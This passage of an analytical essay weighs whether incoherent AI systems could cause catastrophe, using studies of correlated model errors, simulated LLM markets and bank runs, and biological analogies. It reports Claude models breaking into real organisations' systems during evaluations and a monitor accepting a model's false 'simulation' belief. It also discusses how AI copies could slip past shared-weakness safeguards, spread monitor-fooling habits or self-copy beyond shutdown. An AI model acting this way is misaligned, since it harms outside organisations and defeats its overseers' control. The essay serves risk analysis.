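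The personas might also resemble one another without any copying. Many of these people were talking to the same few models, and those models could have produced similar mystical talk in each conversation independently. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) shows that training can produce odd personas without any users to pass them on. Zhong let a small model score its own answers in 60 training runs, using the same starting model and prompts each time. The results included a blissful persona, one that loved the universe and one that was loyal to the Party, and most were largely self-consistent. Zhong calls this a toy project, and it does not show where the Spiral Personas came from.

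Cancer researchers settled a similar question by tracing descent, first with women's X chromosomes and later with genetic barcodes. Researchers could trace descent among AI personas by putting an odd but harmless phrase into a seed text and searching for it in later posts. If the phrase kept appearing in new personas, that would be good evidence of copying.

### Whether the three conditions hold

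The answers differ by level:

| Level | Variation | Copying | Unequal survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours in training | Present: a model answers the same prompt in many ways | Partial: updates make similar answers more likely, but no answer descends from another | Present: the grader's scores decide |
| Models and products | Present: companies build different systems and keep changing them | Partial: companies copy a finished model exactly but redesign its successors | Present: developers and customers drop the ones they do not want |
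| Personas | Present: themes and characters differ | Partial: people repost seed texts, but similar personas may also arise independently | Partial: some texts probably spread further, but nobody has measured why |

The evidence is therefore strongest for selection in training, though this is also the kind most likely to produce a coherent system. Selection also happens in the market, but people make the decisive choices there, and they can change the rules as well as the products. The closest match to a tumour would be a population of AI agents that copy themselves and compete without anyone choosing among them. Neither the training results nor the reports about personas describe such a population.

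## Checking whether errors spread among AI agents

A market crash, a bank run or a riot needs only enough people or programs doing the same thing at about the same time, without anything having to reproduce. AI agents could do this because they make the same mistakes or because they react to one another. When there are many agents, even a slight tendency to make the same mistakes can have a large effect.

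Suppose 10,000 trading agents each get an order wrong by one share, and are as likely to buy one too many (+1) as one too few (−1). If their errors are independent, most of them cancel out, and the total is typically about 100 shares. Now suppose each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.01, on a scale where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they always match. Nobody would notice this by comparing two agents, which would make the same error 50.5 percent of the time instead of 50. But the total would typically be about 1,005 shares. For N agents and a correlation of ρ, the formula is:

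typical total = √(N + N(N − 1)ρ)

| Agents | Typical total, independent errors | Typical total, correlation of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,005 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 100,005 |

Adding agents does not remove the shared part of the error. The average of 10,000 agents with this correlation is only about as accurate as the average of 99 independent ones.

Shared errors alone would not make a crash, though. They push prices once, and the effect stops there without positive feedback.

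### Whether models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models that answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, pairs did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

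The questions may explain part of this, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people who took the same test would probably choose them too. But the errors add up in the same way whatever makes them match.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers, each of whom interviewed the quarter of applicants that a randomly chosen language model ranked highest. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 percent if employers had chosen at random. Some of these people were presumably unsuitable for the job, so not all of the difference is error.

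Accurate models often agree simply because they are both right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a measure that has the following form:

similarity = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. For two models that each get 80 percent of four-option questions right, it is about 65 percent. If they actually agree 80 percent of the time, their similarity is about 0.42.

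Goel and colleagues sorted 130 open models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. The researchers also had nine models judge other models' answers, and the judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. This is a problem for any company that uses one AI system to check another.

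A third study's result is more striking but harder to interpret. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for people. But if two forecasters both give an event a 30 percent chance and it happens, both will be off by 70 points, even if 30 percent was a sensible estimate. Surprising events therefore make errors match even when the forecasters share no fault. The figure for people also comes from other research.

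Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had spread to people. After ChatGPT's release, forecasts on Metaculus moved towards the models' answers, but they were also moving towards the truth, and this explained the shift. The test was too small to rule out a modest influence.

These studies used models from 2025 or earlier. If the trend Kim and Goel found has continued, today's models share more of their mistakes.

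### Language models as traders

Early experiments suggested that language models would calm markets. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) had models trade an asset of known value in a set-up in which human traders often create bubbles. Prices mostly stayed near that value, though the models' strategies varied less than people's do.

In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic experiments on herd behaviour with AI models. The models relied more on their own information than on what others were doing. They made rational decisions 61 to 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 percent for people, according to Blockworks' *Thursday Links*. However, explicit instructions to maximise profit could induce them to follow the herd.

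Later work found much more variety. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, put 15 models through a laboratory market that economists had designed for people. Six agents forecast the price of an asset over 50 periods, and earned more when their forecasts were accurate. Their own forecasts determined the price:

price = (average forecast + 3) ÷ 1.05

The asset's fair value is 60, and the price is 60 if everyone forecasts that. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98, so a shared wrong forecast is nearly correct about the price.

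When all six agents were copies of one model, the result depended on the model. Four models always produced a bubble, in which the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. A fifth model did so in 40 percent of runs, and the other ten never did. Groups of people had produced bubbles in five of six markets.

Saxena and colleagues then combined six different models, only two of which produced bubbles by themselves. About half of the 50 runs had a bubble, and some of these bubbles came after a long calm. The same group of models could behave very differently from one run to the next, as Granovetter's crowds could.

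Two of the more advanced models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash, kept the price at or near 60 when they traded only with their own copies. Saxena and colleagues placed each among five copies of Qwen3-14B, a model that always produced bubbles. Both soon stopped forecasting the fair value and followed the trend. GPT-5 Mini damped the swings, and the first bubble peaked after an average of 9.2 periods, compared with 6.6 when all six agents were Qwen3-14B. With Gemini-3-Flash, the first bubble peaked sooner, after an average of 6.1 periods.

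Gemini-3-Flash was working out what the other agents would forecast, and it earned about two-thirds more than GPT-5 Mini. It may have had an unfair advantage, because it recognised the published experiment. Still, the agent that pursued its own earnings more skilfully made the market less stable, so greater coherence would not necessarily have helped.

Instructions can also push agents in the same direction. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, tested 14 models in markets of 20 or 24 agents and found that the models tended to expect recent price changes to continue. Prompts that discouraged such habits made bubbles smaller, and prompts that encouraged them made bubbles larger. A company that gives thousands of agents the same instructions could therefore stabilize or destabilize all of them at once.

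### Runs and beliefs that spread

Language models amplified trouble much more consistently when they played depositors. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, gave each of 15 copies of a model a deposit in a bank that would survive if they left their money there. The agents could not talk to one another but could see the bank's finances from the previous round.

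The researchers tested seven models five times each. The bank failed in 27 of the 35 runs, or 77 percent. It failed in every run with four of the models and in none with DeepSeek's model. In a similar game, a company's lenders had to decide whether to renew their loans, and the company defaulted in 83 percent of runs.

These rates are not forecasts for real banks, because Fu and colleagues chose conditions close to the tipping point. When they made conditions easier, four of the models still lost 17 of 20 banks. The method may also have made runs more likely, because agents stated a probability of withdrawing and a computer then drew the decision at random. An agent that stated a probability of only 5 percent in each of the 12 rounds would have a 46 percent chance of withdrawing at least once, and one needless withdrawal could alarm the others.

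Fu and colleagues then allowed the agents to make promises that the simulation enforced:

| Arrangement | Bank fails | Company defaults |
|---|---|---|
| No promises | 77% | 83% |
| The bank or company pays agents to stay | 46% | 49% |
| The bank or company asks agents to stay without payment | 29% | 37% |
| Agents form their own coalition | 26% | 43% |

Payment worked less well, partly because it added to what the bank or company owed. Promises helped most when many agents made them early, because the others could then see that a run was less likely. As with deposit insurance, this did not require changing the agents' goals.

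Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, let the agents read one another's posts. They modelled three banks on those involved in the panic of March 2023, gave each 50 depositors, and scripted trouble at the one representing Silicon Valley Bank. In the main simulation, 30 percent of that bank's depositors withdrew and it failed. The bank representing First Republic had started in better shape, but it then lost 40 percent of its depositors and failed too. A safer regional bank lost only 6 percent.

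Rajan and Ruaño also varied how fear could spread. First Republic never failed when they removed all the links. It failed in 5 percent of runs when only its own customers were connected, in 20 percent when the only links were some customers who connected the two banks, and in 65 percent with both kinds of connection. When news of the first bank's trouble also affected First Republic directly, it failed in 85 percent of runs.

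The agents therefore amplified the shock, but much of the result came from the researchers' choices. They had tuned the simulation to the events of 2023, so its match with those events is weak evidence. Replacing the language model with a simple formula gave a similar pattern, which suggests that the connections mattered more than anything specific to AI.

Behaviour can also spread when no money is at stake. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues found that groups of language models settled on shared conventions without a leader. The groups developed strong preferences that their members did not have individually, and a small minority that stuck to a different convention could get the rest of the group to adopt it.

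### What regulators say about AI trading

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has warned about shared errors since at least November 2024. Investment Executive quotes its warning that common models and data "could lead to increased correlations in trading, lending and pricing". Reports from the OECD and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, raise similar concerns, according to *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026).

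Failures of this kind can happen without AI agents. In July 2024, a faulty update to widely used security software crashed computers around the world. Wealth Professional's *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* puts the losses at about $5.4 billion.

Regulators' most recent warnings focus less on trading agents than on other risks. In August 2026 the FSB's chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors about borrowing in financial markets and the risks of frontier AI (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). The blogger elmerdata points out in *AI Is Now a Financial Stability Problem* that Bailey names cyber risk as the AI danger and does not call autonomous agents a threat to the whole system. In a Federal Reserve survey described in WICPA's *Fed survey* (2025), 30 percent of market contacts named AI as a possible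 shock, but they mainly worried that AI companies' share prices would fall.

The FSB has also settled on 12 practices for financial firms that adopt AI. The June draft covered topics such as risk assessment, human oversight and cybersecurity, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026). Such practices help a firm control its own systems but would help less in a run where each firm's agent was behaving sensibly, so regulators also need to know how many firms depend on the same models. A-Team Insight's *FSB Guidance for Supervisors* describes indicators the FSB has proposed for tracking this.

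### Single agents that broke into real systems

The groups in these experiments handled pretend money, but in 2026 single agents did real harm. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's fuller assessment in September added a fourth incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case, from the UK AI Security Institute's tests, that the September assessment does not cover.

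In all four incidents, the models had to find a piece of hidden information on a practice target. They were told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. Anthropic attributes the models' behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, which led them to dismiss signs that the systems they were attacking were real. It found no concealment, no coordination with other agents and no goal beyond the assigned task, though it has examined the fourth incident only briefly.

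The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's researchers reran it from several points with clearer evidence that its surroundings were real, but it generally continued unless the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw the same evidence without the earlier work were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

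Whether this was incoherence depends on the kind of incoherence meant. Within each run, the models were quite coherent. They worked on the exercise for about 10 to 34 hours, and when one approach failed, Mythos 5 tried another. This is worrying for anyone who expects current models to lose track of a harmful project before it does damage.

The models were less consistent between runs. One of them, an internal research model, stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. But when researchers reran it from earlier points, it usually continued, so it may have stopped only by chance. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked the same real company in four separate runs because the company shared a name with the fictional target. The four agents had no contact with one another but made the same error, and shared errors like this do not cancel out.

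The incidents are therefore best described as coherent pursuit of a narrow task, although the models' beliefs and restraint were inconsistent. The models' aims apparently went no further than the exercise, unlike those of Bostrom's pi machine. Like industrial accidents, the incidents began with a faulty set-up, but the models, unlike a refinery fire, looked for another way round when something blocked them.

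Anthropic was investigating its own products, and METR, an independent evaluation organisation, is now examining the same incidents. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. This is only partly reassuring, because many of those runs presumably gave the model no chance to reach outside systems. The search also relied on Claude to review suspicious transcripts, and Claude may miss some of the same things the agents missed.

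In one of Anthropic's tests, a false belief spread in a small way from one AI system to another. Anthropic gave the Mythos 5 transcript to a monitor that reads a model's reasoning to look for sabotage and extreme recklessness. The monitor accepted the claim that the environment was simulated and missed the incident. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour.

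### What a catastrophe would also need

The experiments and break-ins were all small. The markets had 6 to 24 agents, the largest banking simulation had 150 depositors, and each break-in involved a single agent. Shared errors would add up in a larger population, but nobody can tell from six traders how a million would behave. More variety might damp the swings, as GPT-5 Mini did, or a few skilled agents might make them worse.

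Access was also limited, since the simulated depositors controlled only their own money and the break-ins affected a small number of organisations. To cause a catastrophe, agents would need to control something most people cannot do without, such as electricity, payments or food supplies, and disrupt it faster than people could restore it.

The break-ins were slow compared with the flash crash of 2010, and a person watching could have stepped in. But Anthropic did not find the fourth incident, which happened in January 2026, until August. A slower pace gives people time to intervene only if they notice what the agent is doing.

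People could also have switched off every one of these agents. That would no longer be true if agents copied themselves onto machines their developers did not control. And if hospitals, banks and power companies came to depend on agents so heavily that shutting them down would cause a disaster, people might hesitate too long to do it, even if the agents did not resist or share a goal.

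## Objections that apply to every comparison

One objection is that tumours, snakes, crashes and bank runs tell us nothing about an incoherent AI, even if every fact about them is correct. In these cases the parts behave fairly consistently, and only the whole lacks a goal. But Sohl-Dickstein (2023) is writing about a single system that does not pursue any consistent goal, and a bank run can't show what such a system would do.

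### One model, many copies

Amodei expects that the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, either together or on unrelated tasks. A model can be incoherent across runs while each copy sticks to one aim until its task is done, as the Claude models did during their break-ins. *Notes on the Hot Mess Theory of AI Misalignment* makes the related point that language models can play different characters, some more goal-directed than others, and that a superintelligent agent with several distinct personalities might still cause a catastrophe.

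Suppose one run in 100,000 adopts a harmful aim and keeps to it. Ten million runs would include about 100 of these. If they all had the same aim, they could cooperate. If their aims were spread evenly over 50 possibilities, only about two would share any given aim, and runs with different aims might get in one another's way, though they could still do a lot of damage separately.

Much of the objection holds even if this reply is correct. The harm comes from agents that are coherent for as long as they need to be, so incoherence between runs doesn't protect people, but it isn't the source of the danger. The reply also doesn't address a system that keeps dropping its aims within a single run, which would still struggle with any project that takes longer than its aims last.

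An AI catastrophe might not require a long project. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that existential risk does not depend on hostility or an intention to harm, because a single action may start a process that continues with no further help from AI. Trade helped carry the chytrid fungus to new continents, where it then spread among the frogs. If an AI system released a dangerous germ by mistake, the outbreak would likewise continue whatever the system did next. This is possible in principle, but very few single actions start anything that large.

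### Whether a catastrophe needs a coherent agent

The blogger Gwern thinks Sohl-Dickstein's argument fails even for a single system. Commenting on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a forum post about Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 essay, Gwern reads the essay as assuming that one agent can harm another only if it is more coherent. Gwern imagines amoebas using the same argument to conclude that humans are no threat because they are much less consistent than amoebas, even though people kill amoebas all the time by washing or pouring bleach down the drain. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* calls Gwern's comment a sufficient refutation of the essay.

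Gwern considers a weaker claim, that an incoherent agent is less dangerous than its power alone would suggest. But then someone has to estimate how much less dangerous it is, and estimates of an agent's power may already include the effects of its incoherence.

The parody shows that a less coherent agent can destroy a more coherent one, but a person who pours bleach down a drain is coherent for the few seconds it takes. Amoebas are also an odd choice of victim because, as Gwern points out, they live everywhere people do. Humans have accidentally killed vast numbers of them without coming close to wiping them out.

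Part of the disagreement comes from using "coherence" for two things, which a commenter on the critique of the Hot Mess paper suggests separating. Relative coherence is how well an agent's parts work together, compared with how well they could work if slightly rearranged. Absolute coherence is the ability to put many things together. Google probably had more relative coherence when it had fewer than ten employees, but it can organise much larger projects now. Sohl-Dickstein's survey may mostly have measured relative coherence, whereas an AI takeover would depend on absolute coherence.

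Amodei rejects the idea that an AI must have one narrow goal to be dangerous, but he still lists coherence among the ingredients of existential danger, along with intelligence, agency and poor controllability. He and Sohl-Dickstein therefore disagree mainly about how likely AI systems are to be coherent enough to cause a catastrophe, and less about whether a catastrophe requires coherence.

### What the historical record can show

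No riot, bank run or market crash has ended human society, and deliberate projects have killed far more people than these events have. The Second World War killed tens of millions, and organisers directed the genocide in Rwanda. If leaderless crowds and markets were as dangerous as planners, we would expect their death tolls to be similar.

Disease is the main exception. The Black Death was an unplanned catastrophe that killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, although European society recovered. But plague bacteria multiply inside their victims, which gives them a way to spread that a bank run does not have.

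The historical record also can't include the end of humanity, because nobody would be left to write it down. If some process had a 10 percent chance each century of killing everyone on each of 1,000 inhabited planets, about 349 planets would still have inhabitants after ten centuries. If the chance were 1 percent, about 904 would. In both cases, the survivors would find no such extinction in their planet's history. Some philosophers would say that survivors should still think the lower risk more likely, because it leaves more survivors, but others reject that way of counting.

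Survivorship bias hides only disasters that kill everyone who could have recorded them. If a bank run had ever destroyed a country, its neighbours would have noticed. A process that sometimes killed everyone would probably also sometimes kill most people, leaving survivors to record it. The bias would hide planned and unplanned extinctions equally well, so it is no reason to think that unplanned ones are the greater danger.

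We can observe what happened to other species despite survivor bias. In *Theory and classification of mass extinction causation*, Algeo and Shen (2023) attribute the loss of many large American mammals to the arrival of human hunters about 15,000 to 13,000 years ago. They reject climate change as the explanation because the losses were among large animals and because earlier ice ages had ended without similar losses. Large animals also disappeared when people reached Australasia, Madagascar and New Zealand.

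The hunters presumably wanted food, and none of them had to want an extinction. Many capable agents with ordinary aims wiped out less capable creatures, which is uncomfortably close to what people fear from AI. But each hunter could plan, and the animals could not organise a defence. The early losses also amounted to only a fraction of 1 percent of the species on earth.

### The rise of oxygen

Cyanobacteria, microbes that use sunlight to split water and give off oxygen as waste, changed the whole planet. About 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen rose from about one part per million of the atmosphere or less to probably about 1 percent, according to *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*. The oxygen probably also reduced methane, which warms the planet, and so helped bring on ice ages in which ice reached close to the equator.

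Cyanobacteria seem to have existed long before this, so something must have held them back. Olejarz, Iwasa and colleagues (2021), in *The Great Oxygenation Event as a consequence of ecological dynamics*, model their competition with other bacteria that also live on sunlight but use dissolved iron, or something similar, where cyanobacteria use water. Both kinds need phosphate. In the model's units, the iron-using bacteria can keep cyanobacteria from invading as long as:

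iron supply − phosphate supply > c − 1/c

In one example, the cyanobacteria's reproduction rate, c, is 10 and the phosphate supply is 80. The iron users lose their dominance once the iron supply falls below 89.9. Cyanobacteria then multiply, and their oxygen turns dissolved iron into rust, which deprives the iron users of it. The iron supply would have to rise above about 98.8 before the iron users could return. Between those two figures, either kind of bacteria can dominate, much as Diamond and Dybvig's bank can survive or fail in the same conditions. If geological processes remove oxygen fast enough, however, the change in the model is gradual and reversible.

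Nobody knows how much life the oxygen killed. *The strange history of atmospheric oxygen* calls the extinction one of the most disastrous biological events in the planet's history. Algeo and Shen infer mass deaths because oxygen harms unprotected cells and is toxic to the kinds of microbe that were then dominant. But they describe the evidence of a mass extinction as scant, and ancient microbes left a poor fossil record.

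*Microbial Diversity and Sulfur Cycling in an Early Earth Analogue* adds some indirect evidence from a modern site, where the microbes in oxygen-free conditions are much more diverse than those in water exposed to oxygen. This fits the idea that oxygen drove many kinds of microbe out of most of the world, but we can't work out how many kinds went extinct in the ancient past from a difference between two habitats today.

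The death toll also depends on whether organisms had already adapted to oxygen. In *Oxygen reductase origin followed the great oxidation event*, Trost, Gennis and colleagues (2025) conclude from the distribution of genes that the enzymes that consume oxygen in respiration evolved only after oxygen levels rose. *A diverse Palaeoproterozoic microbial ecosystem implies early eukaryogenesis* cites research that dates most families of oxygen-using proteins to well before the rise, possibly around 3 billion years ago. If the earlier date is right, more microbes may have had some protection. Microbes also had a long time to adapt, since the permanent change took up to 300 million years. Those that can't tolerate oxygen still live in places it doesn't reach.

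The spread of land plants may be a better example of mass death without a planner. Algeo and Shen link it to two of the five largest extinctions since animals became common. Roots helped break down rock, which released nutrients into the sea. Algae then bloomed, and the water lost oxygen. Fossils document these extinctions much better than any that oxygen caused. But the explanation is less certain, because nobody has clear evidence that an important new plant appeared just beforehand.

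The rise of oxygen is excellent evidence that processes without a planner can permanently change a whole planet, but much weaker evidence that they can kill most of what lives there. It is also weak evidence about how such processes would fare against people, because no microbe could see what was happening and try to stop it.

### Opponents who fight back

People can resist an AI by switching off computers, passing laws and going on strike, and overcoming that resistance usually takes planning. A system like Grace's household robot, which never looks for new ways to reach its goal, might not prepare for it.

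Tumours still get past drugs without preparing for them, but only because they have so many cells:

expected survivors = number of cells × chance of surviving drug A × chance of surviving drug B

In the earlier example, 1,000 of a tumour's billion cells survived one drug. If one cell in a million also survives a second drug, independently of the first, the expected number that survive both is 0.001, so the tumour will probably be gone. Blind variation does well against one obstacle but badly against several at once, whereas a planner could look for a way round all of them.

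AI systems could be numerous enough to get past safeguards that rarely fail. If ten million copies each tested a safeguard once, with a one-in-a-million chance of failure, about ten would get past it. A second, independent safeguard of the same quality would cut the expected number to 0.00001. But safeguards may share a weakness. If the second one misses a tenth of what gets past the first, about one copy still gets through. For example, Anthropic's monitor shared a weakness with Claude Mythos 5 when it accepted the model's mistaken belief that it was in a simulation.

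Selection across generations is harder to find among AI agents. A drug-resistant cell passes its mutation on to its descendants, but an AI agent that gets past a safeguard by luck does not automatically pass on the trick. Other copies would have to read about it, or developers would have to train on the result. Training does provide many rounds of selection, so if developers rewarded agents whose work passed a monitor, habits that fooled the monitor could spread much as drug resistance does. But developers can stop the training, and it might instead produce an agent that plans toward a goal.

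People can also lose without being outwitted, because they respond too slowly. At 50 times human speed, an AI agent would do a 40-hour week's work in 48 minutes. Even a slow process can do serious harm if nobody acts. Scientists identified the chytrid fungus only after the worst decade of frog declines, and in Itaewon the police had hours of warning but did not control the crowd.

A response may also fail because the harm looks like success. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people might not notice that they were losing influence to AI, or might not coordinate to stop it. The economy could grow quickly while people's share of economic power shrank. Voters might ask the state to protect their jobs, but companies that profited from replacing workers could spend some of the profits on changing policy and public opinion.

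Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario leaves out meaningful opposition. He says the same of a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption build up until society collapses. He argues that feedback in both scenarios only makes things worse. He expects people to interpret what is happening, form movements and resist, so the trend might slow, split or reverse. He also warns that the resulting conflicts could be among the most serious disruptions, and could start before AI is powerful enough to justify the fears behind them.

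Jedlička is right that a forecast should not assume people will be passive. But Kulveit and colleagues consider opposition, and they give a reason it might weaken over time. A strike works only while a company needs its workers, so people who waited until AI had replaced them would have lost one of their best ways to resist.
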